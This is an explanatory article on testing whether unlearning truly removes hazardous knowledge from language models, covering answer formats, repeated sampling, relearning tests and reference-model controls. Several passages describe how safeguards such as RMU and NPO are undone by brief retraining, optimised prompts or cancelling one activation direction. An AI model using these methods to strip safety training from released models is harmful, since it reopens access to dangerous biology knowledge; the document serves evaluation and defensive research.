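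The model also has to keep answering harmless questions. Training Zephyr to say "I don't know" about hazardous biology cut its success at following instructions on common-sense questions from 99% to 27%. Its score on MMLU, the usual companion test, fell by only about one point, so MMLU alone would not have shown the larger drop.

The argument is much weaker for a model whose weights anyone can download. Users can read the probabilities of the answer letters, as the testing software does, or train the model further until it stops refusing. If such a model declines to answer every hazardous question but scores 70% under forced choice, its refusals offer little protection.

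## Changing the form of the answer

Forced choice avoids refusals by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the four answer letters. A tester can also read the answer the model writes, compare the probabilities of the options' full texts, ask whether a single statement is true, or remove the options and grade a free answer. An unlearned model can seem to lack knowledge in one format and to have it in another.

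### Formats and what they reward

Most WMDP scores use the most probable letter:

answer = the letter ℓ among A, B, C and D with the highest Pr(ℓ | question and options)

The main alternative compares the texts of the options:

answer = the option a with the highest log Pr(a | question) / |a|

In a cloze test, the prompt doesn't list the options. The tester runs the model once per option and measures how likely that option's text is as a continuation of the question. For an option a, log Pr(a | question) is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and |a| is the number of tokens.

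Without the division by length, long options would usually lose, because every extra token lowers the total log-probability. But the division can favour long options too much. Suppose a question asks which wood makers use for the top of a violin. The model gives "spruce", a single token, a probability of 20%. "Brazilian rosewood" takes three tokens, with probabilities of 2%, 60% and 95%. The model is about 18 times as likely to write "spruce", but the average log-probability is −1.61 for spruce and −1.49 for rosewood, so the model gets the question wrong. The score also depends on wording, since a model that would write "4" may give little probability to "four".

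| Format | Options visible? | Expected score without knowledge | What it mainly rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable letter | Yes | 25% | Recognising the answer and comparing options |
| Written letter | Yes | 25%, or less if the model doesn't always write a letter | The same, plus following the format |
| Cloze | No | 25% | Recognising the answer without comparison |
| Yes or no | One at a time | 50%, with equal numbers of true and false statements | Recognising a single answer |
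| Free answer | No | Usually close to 0% | Producing the answer |

The same percentage can therefore mean different things. A score of 25% suggests blind guessing when the model picks from four lettered options, but a model that writes the right answer to a quarter of open questions knows a good deal.

### Letters and written answers

The answer letter to which a model assigns the highest probability often differs from the one in its written answer. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that the two differed on 51.4% of MMLU questions for Llama2-7b-Chat, which scored 34.9% by letter and 41.0% by written answer. *Look at the Text* (2024) reports a larger gap for Gemma-7b-Inst, which scored 30.2% by letter and 50.8% by written answer, and almost no gap for a Mistral model. None of these models had undergone unlearning, but Gemma's letter score is about the same as Zephyr's on WMDP biology after RMU.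 After correction for chance, the estimated share of questions Gemma can answer is 7% by letter and 34% by written answer.

*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two ways that scoring a model's first token can fail. The model may start a sentence, such as "I believe the answer is A", so the letter comes too late to count. It may also begin with a letter used as an ordinary word, as in "A possible answer could be C".

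In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) checked for such gaps in models treated with eight unlearning methods. They counted an answer as correctly formatted only if the model's next token was one of the four letters. Only 40% of the RMU model's answers met this condition, and about 40% of those were correct. ELM trains a model to imitate a copy of itself prompted to act as a novice. Of the ELM model's answers, 90% met the condition and about 30% were correct.

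Jang and colleagues gave badly formatted answers a score of 25%, the chance level. This brings both models to about 30% overall:

RMU: 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 25% = 31%

ELM: 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 25% = 29.5%

If badly formatted answers counted as wrong, the RMU model would score 16% and the ELM model 27%. A reader would then think that RMU had removed much more knowledge, although the difference comes from how often each model answers with a letter.

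Written and letter accuracy were strongly correlated across the methods, and Jang and colleagues conclude that the models aren't hiding knowledge behind bad formatting. The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two scores can differ only on badly formatted answers if a model always writes its most probable token. When that token is one of the four letters, it must also be the most probable of the four. Letter accuracy on the badly formatted answers alone would be a more direct check. If the RMU model's overall letter accuracy was about 30%, as in other studies, it got roughly 23% of the badly formatted answers right, so the conclusion is probably correct for RMU.

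### Hiding the other options

EleutherAI converted the WMDP biology questions into a cloze test. It dropped 197 questions that make no sense without the options, such as those with "both A and C" as an answer, and kept 1,076. The table compares the results with those on the 868 questions left after removing the giveaways.

| Model | All 1,273 questions | 868 questions | Cloze, 1,076 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
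| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4% | 64.6% | 46.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% | 58.3% | 42.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.0% | 52.4% | 36.2% |
| EleutherAI, unfiltered | 52.8% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| EleutherAI, strong filter | 39.9% | 34.7% | about 25% |

The filtered model scores at chance on the cloze test but ten points above chance on the 868 multiple-choice questions. This could mean that it can pick some correct answers only by comparing them with the alternatives. However, every model in the table scores lower without the options, including those whose hazardous knowledge nobody tried to reduce.

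Compared with the unfiltered model, the filtered model scored 8.5 points lower on the multiple-choice questions and about 11 points lower on the cloze test. The filter had a similar effect in both formats, so the filtered model's remaining ten points probably come largely from what any model can do when it sees four options together.

The cloze test is also difficult for models of this size. The unfiltered model appears to have learned only 15% of the answers, compared with 24% on the multiple-choice questions, so there is less knowledge for a filter to remove. Gemma 3 4B beats the unfiltered model by eight points on the full multiple-choice test but ties with it on the cloze test.

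The format also affects which safeguard looks better. Filtering gave slightly lower scores than circuit breaking on the cloze test, but higher scores on the 868 multiple-choice questions.

### Yes or no

In *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama 3.1 8B forget facts about people with Wikipedia articles. One method, WHP+, is a form of obfuscation. It hides the facts behind false ones by training the model on passages about other people, with their names replaced by the target's. The researchers' own method, DF-MCQ, trains the model to give every answer letter the same probability on multiple-choice questions about the target. They then asked the model about the same people in several formats.

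| Model | Says yes to true statements | Says yes to false statements | Five-option accuracy | Refuses open questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 48% | 74.3% | 0% |
| WHP+ | 100% | 100% | 36.7% | 9.2% |
| DF-MCQ | 78% | 66% | 18.9% | 92.7% |

The false statements in the table use wrong answers that did not appear in the obfuscation passages. The WHP+ model answers yes to any question that contains the target's name, so its answers don't indicate which statements are true. A test with only true statements would therefore suggest that WHP+ had removed nothing.

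The five-option questions do reveal knowledge, since chance is 20% and a score of 36.7% corresponds to knowing 21% of the answers. A tester could look for the same knowledge in the yes-or-no format by asking about each option separately and comparing the probabilities of "yes". This would largely cancel out a general preference for "yes", just as rotating the options largely cancels out a preference for particular letters.

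For DF-MCQ, the five-option test is less convincing than the yes-or-no questions, because the method trains the model to give even probabilities in the five-option format. On the yes-or-no questions, the model still accepts true statements 12 percentage points more often than false ones, but with only 23 true statements, that difference could easily be chance.

### The same prompt, two scores

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, tried to recover unlearned knowledge with an optimised prompt. With this prompt, accuracy on the WMDP biology questions was 53.9% when the most probable letter counted as the model's answer, but 26.3% when they checked its free answers. They conclude that such prompts may raise multiple-choice accuracy without showing that the model has the information.

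The gap is smaller when each score is corrected for guessing. Correcting 53.9% for chance suggests that the model knew 39% of the answers. Guessing earns almost nothing on free answers, so 26.3% would mean that the model could write about a quarter of them, which is a lot for a model that is supposed to have forgotten them. But the paper's text describes the second format as open-ended generation, while a figure caption refers to a method based on the options' text. If the researchers compared the probabilities of the four texts, 26.3% is about what guessing would produce.

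In another experiment, Feng and colleagues compared Zephyr-7B with its RMU and NPO versions on the first 100 questions of each WMDP subject. For each question, they searched for the shortest added string that made the model answer correctly, and counted a success if the string was short enough. The table shows how unlearning changed the success rate.

| What the model had to do | After RMU | After NPO |
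|---|---|---|
| Rank the correct letter above the other three | Slightly lower | Slightly lower |
| Rank the correct letter above every other token | Much lower | Much lower |
| Write the text of the correct option | Lower | Higher |

By the last measure, NPO seems to have made the answers easier to extract than they were before unlearning. This result may be misleading, because an optimised string can itself supply information. A different summary of the writing task also gives the opposite result. The researchers divided the length of each biology answer by the length of the shortest string that produced it, so a higher ratio means that the answer is easier to extract. The median ratio was 2.50 for the base model, 1.58 after NPO and 1.25 after RMU. By this measure, NPO did remove or suppress some knowledge, though less than RMU.

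Feng and colleagues recommend testing for the unlearned information in several formats and publishing all the results in a matrix.

### Twelve methods compared

In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (first released in October 2025 and due to be presented in February 2027), Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027) tested twelve unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B with both letter answers and free answers. They graded the free answers with a language model that judges whether the correct answer follows from what the tested model wrote, then repeated the grading with a larger model of the same kind and with GPT-4o-mini. The table gives the percentage of answers each judge accepted.

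| Model | Standard judge | Larger judge | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70% | 72% | 62% |
| After ELM | 38% | 40% | 31% |
| After DPO | 24% | 26% | 25% |
| After RMU | 16% | 17% | 12% |
| After NPO | 2% | 2% | 1% |

NPO and RMU score almost the same when the models answer by letter, at 28% and 27%. NPO seems to have removed far more knowledge when the models answer freely, but the text its model produces is often not an answer. On one question, both models chose D instead of the correct B. When the same question was asked in the open format, the RMU model wrote a garbled phrase and the NPO model repeated "@nate". Fan and colleagues also examined the scores used to compute the letter probabilities in an example. NPO had lowered the scores of all four letters to similar values, well below those of the tokens in its malformed output, while RMU had mostly changed the order of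 the letters.

A second experiment, on the larger Qwen2.5-14B, shows how much damage a multiple-choice comparison can miss. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the NPO version scored 72% and the RMU version scored 76%. On maths word problems, which require a written solution, the NPO version got none right and the RMU version got 90% right.

The hazard test also may not have measured free production. In Fan and colleagues' printed example, the base model's open answer starts with "B." and copies the text of that option, so the options were probably still in the prompt. If so, a model that copied an option at random would be right 25% of the time. The RMU model's 16% would then be no evidence of remaining knowledge, and its lead over the NPO model might show only that it writes more intelligible text.

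### Drawing several answers

The tests so far take one answer per question, usually the most probable one. Chatbots normally draw each word at random according to its probability, so a user who asks again may get a different answer. Reisizadeh and colleagues therefore measure leak@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers reveals the knowledge. (With graded scores, it is the expected score of the most revealing answer.)

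To estimate it, a tester draws n answers to a question, with n at least as large as k, and counts the number c that reveal the knowledge. Then:

leak@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. Suppose a tester asks a model ten times where Stradivari worked, and two of the answers mention Cremona. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten answers, and 56 of those choices include neither answer that mentions Cremona. The estimate of leak@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%, although a single answer reveals the city only 20% of the time. The tester then averages the estimates over all questions.

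Reisizadeh and colleagues drew 200 answers per question. The table gives their results for a small Llama model on TOFU, the benchmark about invented authors. Researchers can make a reference model for TOFU by leaving some of these authors out of the training.

| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 29% | 64% | 89% |
| After NPO | 21% | 48% | 75% |
| Reference model | 17% | 38% | 62% |
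| After RULE | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4% |

The NPO model scores 75%, but a model that never saw the facts reaches 62% by guessing plausible details. Leak@k therefore needs a floor, measured on such a model for each value of k. The NPO model exceeds that floor by four percentage points with one answer and by 12 with 128, so repeated sampling does make the difference between the two models easier to see.

Reisizadeh and colleagues' method, RULE, scores far below the reference model, and they present this as near-perfect unlearning. RULE may be a good safeguard, but a model that lacked the knowledge would often guess the right answer. A model that almost never gives the right answer must be avoiding it or declining to guess.

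The floor rises even faster with multiple choice. A model that picks one of four letters at random has a 68% chance of being right at least once in four attempts, and 90% in eight. On WMDP biology, the RMU model's leak@k by letter rose with k, but blind guessing alone could produce that rise. The NPO model's score stayed at 26%, so its answers to each question can hardly have varied between attempts. The free answers are better evidence. In those, the RMU model revealed more as the number of samples grew, but only when the sampling settings allowed unlikely words, while the NPO model produced gibberish that revealed nothing.

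### Errors in grading free answers

Free answers avoid letter preference and clues in the options, but a person or program has to grade them. The simplest automatic methods count the words that an answer shares with the correct one. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a WHP+ model wrote that the historian Benedetto Varchi "was born in New York City". The answer is wrong but repeats much of a correct sentence's wording, so it earns partial credit. Reisizadeh and colleagues found the same problem on TOFU, where the correct answers are full sentences but only a few words contain the fact.

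Judges that assess meaning do better, but their scores differ. In Fan and colleagues' study, the three judges gave the ELM model scores of 31%, 38% and 40%. They ranked the main groups of methods similarly, which makes the comparison more trustworthy, but they could still make the same mistakes. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that human grading would add useful evidence.

Leak@k magnifies a judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, it has a 72% chance of flagging at least one of 128 harmless answers to a question. A model without the hazardous knowledge could then seem to leak most of it. Scoring the reference model's answers with the same judge would show how large this effect is.

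Open-ended questions can overstate how much a model has forgotten, because a model that produces only incoherent text gets a perfect score for forgetting. A tester can guard against this by recording wrong answers, refusals and unintelligible replies separately, and by also asking about related harmless subjects. If the model can't explain how yeast makes bread rise, its failure to answer questions about pathogens is weak evidence that it has forgotten the hazardous material.

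### What a gap between formats means

If an unlearned model scores well when it picks a lettered option but badly when it writes its own answers, it may recognise facts that it can no longer produce, or the gap may come from the scoring.

People show a similar gap. Sher, Arshad and colleagues (2026), in *Very short answer questions vs. multiple choice questions in health professions education*, combined results from six groups totalling 1,191 students. In five groups, students scored an average of 0.86 standard deviations lower when they had to write a few words than when they could choose an option. The sixth group scored higher on written answers, and including it made the overall difference no longer significant. That group's study was also the only one in which the investigators marked the written answers by hand.

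A lower score doesn't necessarily mean that the format measures something different. *An experimental comparison of multiple-choice and short-answer questions on a high-stakes test* cites an earlier review by Schuwirth and van der Vleuten, who concluded that the response format has less effect on what a test measures than people tend to think. If every student loses the same number of points, their ranking stays the same. This is less reassuring for unlearning, because the amount of knowledge left also matters and the ranking of RMU and NPO isn't stable across formats.

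To separate the two explanations, a tester can subtract from each score what guessing would earn in that format, then compare the remaining gap between formats with the base model's. If the base model has the same gap, the unlearning method probably didn't cause it. If only the unlearned model has it, the tester can compare the formats on harmless questions. A model that writes good answers about harmless biology but can only recognise the hazardous answers has probably kept some hazardous knowledge that it can't easily express. If it struggles to write about either, the method has damaged its writing.

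The evidence so far favours scoring effects in several cases. EleutherAI's filter lowered scores by similar amounts in both formats, and the NPO models' low free-answer scores accompany a general inability to write. The higher score still matters, because anyone who downloads a model can use whichever format works best. A developer who releases the weights should therefore worry about the format that scores furthest above its floor. With five formats, one will often look high by chance, so the developer should repeat that test on new questions before drawing a conclusion.

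## Testing whether the knowledge comes back

An unlearned model could score at its floor in every format and still contain the knowledge. A relearning test checks for this by training the model further and measuring how quickly or fully its old scores return. Psychologists have used the same idea since the nineteenth century to detect memories that people can't recall.

### Ebbinghaus's savings method

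Hermann Ebbinghaus, in *Memory* (1885), observed that forgotten ideas fade until people can reproduce them only in part and with effort. To measure what remained, he memorised lists of nonsense syllables, waited, and timed how long he took to learn them again:

savings = (first learning time − relearning time) / first learning time

If a list takes 1,000 seconds to memorize the first time and 420 seconds to relearn, the savings are 58%. A list that left no trace in memory would take as long as a new one, so its savings would be zero. SuperMemo, a company that sells learning software, gives Ebbinghaus's results as 58% after 20 minutes, 34% after a day and 21% after 31 days.

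Suppose an unlearned model needs 50 training steps to regain its old score on musical instruments, and a comparable model that never learned about them needs 1,000 steps to reach the same score. The unlearned model needs 95% fewer steps, so it evidently kept some knowledge of instruments. But developers rarely know how many steps the comparable model would need. Deeb and Roger (2024) consider this the main problem with relearning time in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, because without a baseline nobody can tell whether 50 steps is fast.

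### The recovered share

Many studies fix the amount of retraining and report the score afterwards. The recovered share compares the gain with what unlearning took away:

recovered share = (accuracy after retraining − unlearned accuracy) / (base accuracy − unlearned accuracy)

The fraction of lost accuracy that retraining recovers is 0 if retraining changes nothing and 1 if it restores the base model's score. Correcting the base, unlearned and retrained accuracies for chance doesn't change this fraction, because the 25% cancels in each subtraction and the factor of 4/3 cancels in the division.

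Some studies instead divide the accuracy after retraining by the base model's accuracy. Correct guesses inflate this ratio. Zephyr-7B scores 64.4% on the WMDP biology questions, so a model that guessed blindly both before and after retraining would have a ratio of 39%, even though it had recovered no knowledge.

### Recovery from ten unrelated examples

In 2024, Łucki and colleagues retrained three protected versions of Zephyr-7B on ten examples from the retain set, the harmless material that unlearning is supposed to leave intact. The accuracies below are theirs, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

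| Method | Before retraining | After ten unrelated examples | Ratio to base model | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 96% | 92% |
| DPO (refusal training) | 27.9% | 57.0% | 89% | 80% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 82% | 66% |

The choice of measure matters most for NPO, which seems to have lost nearly all its effect when measured by the ratio, but only two thirds when measured by the recovered share. The ten examples were too few to undo NPO, but with 1,000 unrelated examples all three models recovered fully.

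Five examples from the hazardous material brought the RMU model to 62.4%, hardly more than the ten unrelated ones did. (Feng and colleagues quote the 62.4% as a result for unrelated examples, but it belongs to the hazardous set.)

The RMU model answered about 400 more questions correctly, and ten harmless examples can't have contained those answers. Skilful guessing is also unlikely to explain the gain, because the model scored 61.6%, while the best of EleutherAI's large models scored 55% when shown only the options. The NPO model's 52.7% is less clear-cut because it is below that 55%, although EleutherAI's much smaller filtered models scored only about 40% even when shown the questions.

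Łucki and colleagues also restored the RMU model's accuracy without changing any weights, by cancelling a single direction in the activations at each layer. Its score rose to 64.7%, slightly above the base model's. The same method brought the DPO model to 50.7% and the NPO model to 45.1%. Such a small edit probably couldn't supply hundreds of answers, so the knowledge was almost certainly still in the weights, at least for RMU.

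### Recovery in written answers

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed the answer options so that models couldn't use clues in them. They retrained unlearned versions of Zephyr on general background paragraphs that didn't directly answer any test question, then had another model grade written answers to 70 WMDP questions. Retraining raised the NPO model's average grade from 1.0 to 5.1, compared with 5.9 for the base model, and so recovered 83% of the loss. For two other unlearning methods, it recovered 83% and 85%.

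These shares probably overstate how many facts came back. Answers get higher grades for being relevant to the question, and NPO models often write gibberish, so an NPO model could earn a much better grade just by writing sensible sentences about the subject again.

An experiment with harmless text in the same paper avoids this problem by testing whether the model produces one name. Hu and colleagues made a Llama model forget the Harry Potter novels, then retrained it on extracts that didn't contain "Hermione" or "Granger". After light unlearning, the model produced the missing name in more than 70% of tests. The name came back less often after longer unlearning, which could mean that more of the knowledge was gone or that the model was more damaged.

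### Facts that don't reveal one another

Retraining a model on a few unrelated examples may be too weak to uncover well-hidden knowledge. Retraining on a lot of related text is stronger, but may teach the model the answers. Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by using facts that reveal nothing about one another. For instance, knowing that Pac-Man came out in 1980 doesn't help anyone work out that Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975.

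They applied unlearning to 785 such facts, retrained the model on 628 of them and tested it on the other 157. If unlearning had removed the facts, the retraining should not have helped with those 157. If it had only made the model unwilling or unable to use them, undoing this for some facts might undo it for the rest.

The design follows from an exact definition of removal. Let Y be the correct answer to a question that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let θ be the trained model's weights and U the unlearning method. The method has removed the fact completely if

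I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the organisation had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the unlearned weights would not be predictably different. Nobody can rerun history to check this, so Deeb and Roger use accuracy on the held-out facts as a substitute. High accuracy implies that the weights still carry information about the answers. Low accuracy is weaker evidence, because a better method might still extract them.

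Deeb and Roger needed independent facts, but WMDP contains duplicates and many questions that depend on the same knowledge. After strict filtering, they kept only 785 of its 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions. They also used the dates of twentieth-century events and questions from distantly related MMLU subjects.

Most of the knowledge survived all three unlearning methods tested: RMU, gradient difference, and training on random wrong answers. After retraining, each unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts was at least 88% of the base model's accuracy after the same retraining. This is a ratio of raw accuracies, so it is higher than the recovered share would be. For example, if the base model scored 70% and the unlearned model went from 30% to 61.6%, the ratio would be 88% but the recovered share would be 79%.

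The dates are particularly good evidence. A model can't pick 1975 over 1971, 1973 and 1978 by choosing the longest option, although it might learn to avoid the earliest and latest years.

The 88% applies only to facts the model learned in its original training. Deeb and Roger also taught a model invented birthdays and then tried to remove them, and less of this knowledge came back. TOFU and similar benchmarks also teach the model invented facts before unlearning, so a method that passes a relearning test on them may still fail on knowledge from the original training.

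Deeb and Roger checked that the test could detect hidden knowledge by building a model that was certain to contain some. They trained birthdays into the first half of its layers and then applied unlearning only to the second half, which left the layers holding the birthdays unchanged. Retraining brought the answers back.

### Models that never had the knowledge

EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* project used models trained on filtered data to test how a model without the knowledge responds to retraining, a comparison the earlier studies lacked.

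In the harsher test, EleutherAI trained the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the biology text that the filter was meant to keep out. The filtered models resisted it more than ten times as long as models protected by methods applied after training, such as circuit breaking. The text came from the collection behind the WMDP questions, so any model that can still learn should eventually pick up some answers from it. The test mainly measures how much training this takes, which for a filtered model is the first learning time in Ebbinghaus's formula. If an unlearned model regains a score in 500 steps that a filtered model has not reached after 10,000, the savings are at least 95%.

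The milder test gives better evidence about hidden knowledge. EleutherAI retrained the same models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which have little to do with hazardous biology. The filtered models' scores didn't change, while circuit breaking quickly stopped working. Since both kinds of model were retrained on the same articles, the articles can't have supplied the answers, so the models with circuit breaking must have had the knowledge before the retraining.

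EleutherAI doesn't claim that the filtered models are safe from retraining. It doesn't consider 10,000 retraining steps very many, and says someone able to run a hundred could probably run thousands. It expects good training data to be harder to get than computing power. None of its safeguards withstood retraining combined with a passage that contained the answer.

### The objection that the test teaches the answers

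Feng and colleagues argue that many such tests can add the knowledge they are meant to detect. To show this for retraining, they wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's 200 invented authors and tested Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed. The model could not have known the answers, but training it on 100 to 500 of the questions significantly raised its accuracy on the others.

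The paper attributes this to spurious patterns in the questions. Some of the improvement could also come from facts in the training questions, because there are ten questions about each author. If the researchers drew the 500 training questions at random, those questions would cover about 94% of the authors, and a fact about an author's home country might help with a question about the same author's books. Neither explanation requires hidden knowledge, so the experiment does show that a rise on held-out questions is not enough to prove suppression.

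Feng and colleagues make a similar argument about prompts. Łucki and colleagues had used a search algorithm to find a 100-token prompt that raised the RMU model's accuracy from 29.9% to 53.9%. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, such a prompt can hold up to 100 × log₂ 32,000, or roughly 1,500 bits. Each answer to a four-option question takes two bits, so Feng and colleagues estimate that conveying 55% of about 1,300 answers takes 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits, which would just fit in the prompt.

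The estimate is actually too generous to the prompt's defenders. A guesser already gets a quarter of the questions right, and an efficient code can choose which questions to get wrong. Information theory gives the minimum per question for 55% accuracy as

2 − H(0.45) − 0.45 × log₂ 3 ≈ 0.29 bits

where H(0.45), about 0.99 bits, is the uncertainty about whether a given answer is right. The total is only about 380 bits, a quarter of the prompt's capacity.

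But a prompt's capacity is only an upper limit on the information it contains. Łucki and colleagues fitted theirs to six questions, whose answers amount to at most 12 bits. The search also kept the unlearned model's activations close to the base model's, so the prompt may carry more than 12 bits, but the extra information is only about how the base model processes those six questions. The search had no access to the answers to the other 1,267 questions, so answers stored in the prompt can't explain why the model got about 305 more questions right with it than without it.

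A test-taking habit can explain at least part of the 53.9% accuracy the model reached with the prompt. "Choose the longest option" takes very few bits to convey and is enough for 46%. The 53.9% is also within the range that EleutherAI's large models reached from the options alone, and Feng and colleagues measured only 26.3% with the same prompt when they didn't score by letter. The result with the prompt is therefore much weaker evidence of surviving knowledge than the 61.6% the same model reached with ten unrelated examples.

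EleutherAI suspects that its filtered models picked up a general trick for multiple-choice questions. It altered the models' activations using a change tuned on 32 questions. This was surprisingly effective at raising scores on the multiple-choice test, but not on the cloze test, where the model can't compare options.

Feng and colleagues also tested whether a prompt can transfer answers. They trained a small Llama model on the WMDP biology test until it overfitted to the answers, then fitted a prompt to that model using seven questions. Adding the prompt raised the original Llama model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. The original model had not undergone unlearning, so the prompt can't have reversed any suppression. It might instead have conveyed answers from the overfitted model, taught the original model a habit, or helped it use what it knew. The experiment doesn't show which. Łucki and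 colleagues' search never involved a model trained on the test answers.

### Giving a reference model the same treatment

Applying a treatment to a reference model, which never had the knowledge, directly shows what the treatment teaches. If the reference model improves as much as the unlearned one, the treatment explains the gain. If only the unlearned model improves, the knowledge was probably already in the model before the treatment.

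The recovered share can include this control. With every accuracy measured after the same retraining:

controlled recovered share = (unlearned model − reference model) / (base model − reference model)

Suppose the developer retrains three models on some of the questions about musical instruments and tests them on others.

| Model | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70% | 72% |
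| Unlearned model | 27% | 60% |
| Reference model | 30% | 38% |

The simple recovered share is 33/43, or 77%. The controlled share is lower, at 22/34, or 65%, because some of the improvement came from the retraining. If the reference model had reached 58%, the simple share would still be 77%, but the controlled share would be only 14%.

The difference could be large on WMDP biology. If an unlearned model guessed at random and retraining taught it only to pick the longest option, its accuracy would rise from 25% to 46%. Given Zephyr's base score of 64.4%, the simple recovered share would be 53%, even though the model had regained no facts. A reference model would probably learn the same habit, which would bring the controlled share close to zero.

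Deeb and Roger ran part of this control. They retrained a model that had never seen the invented birthdays on four fifths of them, and its best accuracy on the rest was 31.2%. That is a little above chance, but it is the best of 36 scores, from six learning rates and six passes through the data. If the scores were independent, a blind guesser's best would be about 30%. The retraining therefore taught the model little about the held-out birthdays, but this doesn't show how much retraining would teach a model about WMDP if it lacked the hazardous knowledge to begin with.

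Researchers who can't afford to train a reference model can use EleutherAI's published models. They could apply an unlearning method to the unfiltered model, retrain both that model and a filtered one, and compare the two. The filtered models are imperfect references, but they are a much better baseline than the 25% expected from guessing.

### Reordered questions with and without a control

Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026) used reference models throughout *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, which studies models that take both images and text. They trained each original model on 1,000 questions and its reference on 900 of them, then tried to make the original model forget the other 100. Their recovery test changed the order of the answer options instead of retraining the model. It counted the forgotten questions that a model got wrong in the original order but right in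 every other order tested.

Across their main experiments, Khan and colleagues found no sign that unlearned models retained hidden knowledge. Unlearned versions of one model, BakLLaVA, recovered 26% of their missed questions on the science benchmark ScienceQA. The reference model, which had never been trained on those questions, also recovered 26%. Without that comparison, the recovery would have looked like clear evidence of hidden knowledge.

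However, the original models had mostly memorised the questions in one layout, so Khan and colleagues trained another model, LLaVA, on several orders of the options to make it learn the content. After unlearning, LLaVA recovered 25% of the ScienceQA questions it had missed, compared with 6% for its reference model. This suggests that unlearning had suppressed some answers in the original layout without removing them.

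The evidence is thin. The reference model missed only 18 of the 100 questions, so its 6% rate comes from a single question, and the true rate could be from almost zero to 27%. On a second benchmark, MMBench, the rates were 9% and 7%. The ScienceQA result also comes from one model family and one training run of the original and reference models. Still, the unlearned models' rate was higher than the reference model's for all six unlearning methods at the two stronger settings.

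The audit also shows how duplicates can spoil a relearning test. MMBench has 4,377 rows but only 1,175 unique questions, because it repeats them with the options in different orders. A random split would put copies of about half the supposedly forgotten questions in the retained data. Retraining on that data would teach the model the answers directly, and the researchers might mistake this for recovery.

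### When the score does not return

If retraining fails to restore the score, the knowledge may be gone, or the retraining may have been too weak. Feng and colleagues found that models tended to recover from fewer examples when the retraining data had the same format as the unlearning data. A tester who picks the wrong format, learning rate or number of steps could miss knowledge that another tester would find. Deeb and Roger therefore tried a range of settings and counted the best result.

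Some methods are designed to make a model harder to retrain. Deeb and Roger tested one called RepNoise. After a wider search for suitable settings, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by retraining the original model. They also warn that their test could miss knowledge if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, because uncovering some facts would not uncover the others.

Damage can also slow relearning. A tester can check for both resistance and damage by teaching the unlearned and reference models new, harmless facts, such as details about imaginary instruments. If the unlearned model also learns these much more slowly than the reference model, its slow recovery on the hazardous questions is poor evidence that the knowledge is gone.

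## A scoring procedure worked through on five model types

No single measure can always tell whether a model has lost knowledge, is suppressing it, or is damaged as a whole. Running several measures in sequence rules out most alternative explanations, because each kind of model stands out on a different measure.

### The procedure

The tester needs the unlearned model, the base model and, if possible, a reference model, and takes all of them through the same steps:

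1. Ask every question, allow the model to decline, and count declined questions as wrong.
2. Ask the declined questions again in new conversations and require a letter.
3. Ask every question in four orders, with the key at each letter once, and add up each option's log-probabilities.
4. Ask the questions without options, and record whether each written answer is correct, wrong, declined or unintelligible.
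5. Ask open questions on harmless subjects, including some close to the forgotten one.
6. Retrain all the models on other facts from the forgotten subject, then repeat step 3.

### Five constructed models

All the numbers in this example are invented. The test has 1,000 questions about musical instruments. Each of the four answer letters is correct for 250 questions, and no question gives away its answer, so the floor is 25%. On a real test, the floor would be the reference model's score.

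The base model answers 600 questions from knowledge and guesses the rest, so it scores 70%. Without the options, it writes the correct answer to 50% of the questions, and it answers 60% of the harmless ones correctly. Retraining on 500 other facts about instruments raises the base model's score from 70% to 72% and the reference model's from 25% to 30%.

The model that always answers A and the model that often declines to answer both retain the correct answers to all 600 questions. The damaged model's choices are unrelated to the questions.

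| Measure | Knows nothing | Always answers A | Rules out one distractor | Often declines | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, declined counted as wrong | 25.0% | 25.0% | 33.3% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Chance-corrected score, 95% interval | 0% ± 3.6 | 0% ± 3.6 | 11% ± 3.9 | 0% ± 3.6 | 0% ± 3.6 |
| Accuracy, four orders combined | 25% | 70% | 33% | 70% | 25% |
| Log score, four orders combined | −1.39 | −0.64 | −1.11 | −0.64 | −1.70 |
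| Questions declined | 0% | 0% | 0% | 64% | 0% |
| Forced accuracy on declined questions | – | – | – | 70% | – |
| Free answers correct | 2% | 50% | 3% | 18% | 0% |
| Harmless open questions correct | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 12% |
| Controlled recovered share | 0% | 95% | 29% | 98% | 10% |

The recovered share compares each model with the reference model after the same retraining. For example, the model that always answers A reaches 70%, so its recovered share is (70 − 30)/(72 − 30), or 95%.

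### Which measure separates which models

Accuracy distinguishes only the model that can rule out one distractor from the rest. A developer who wanted the lowest score would choose any of the other four over it, including the two that still know 600 answers.

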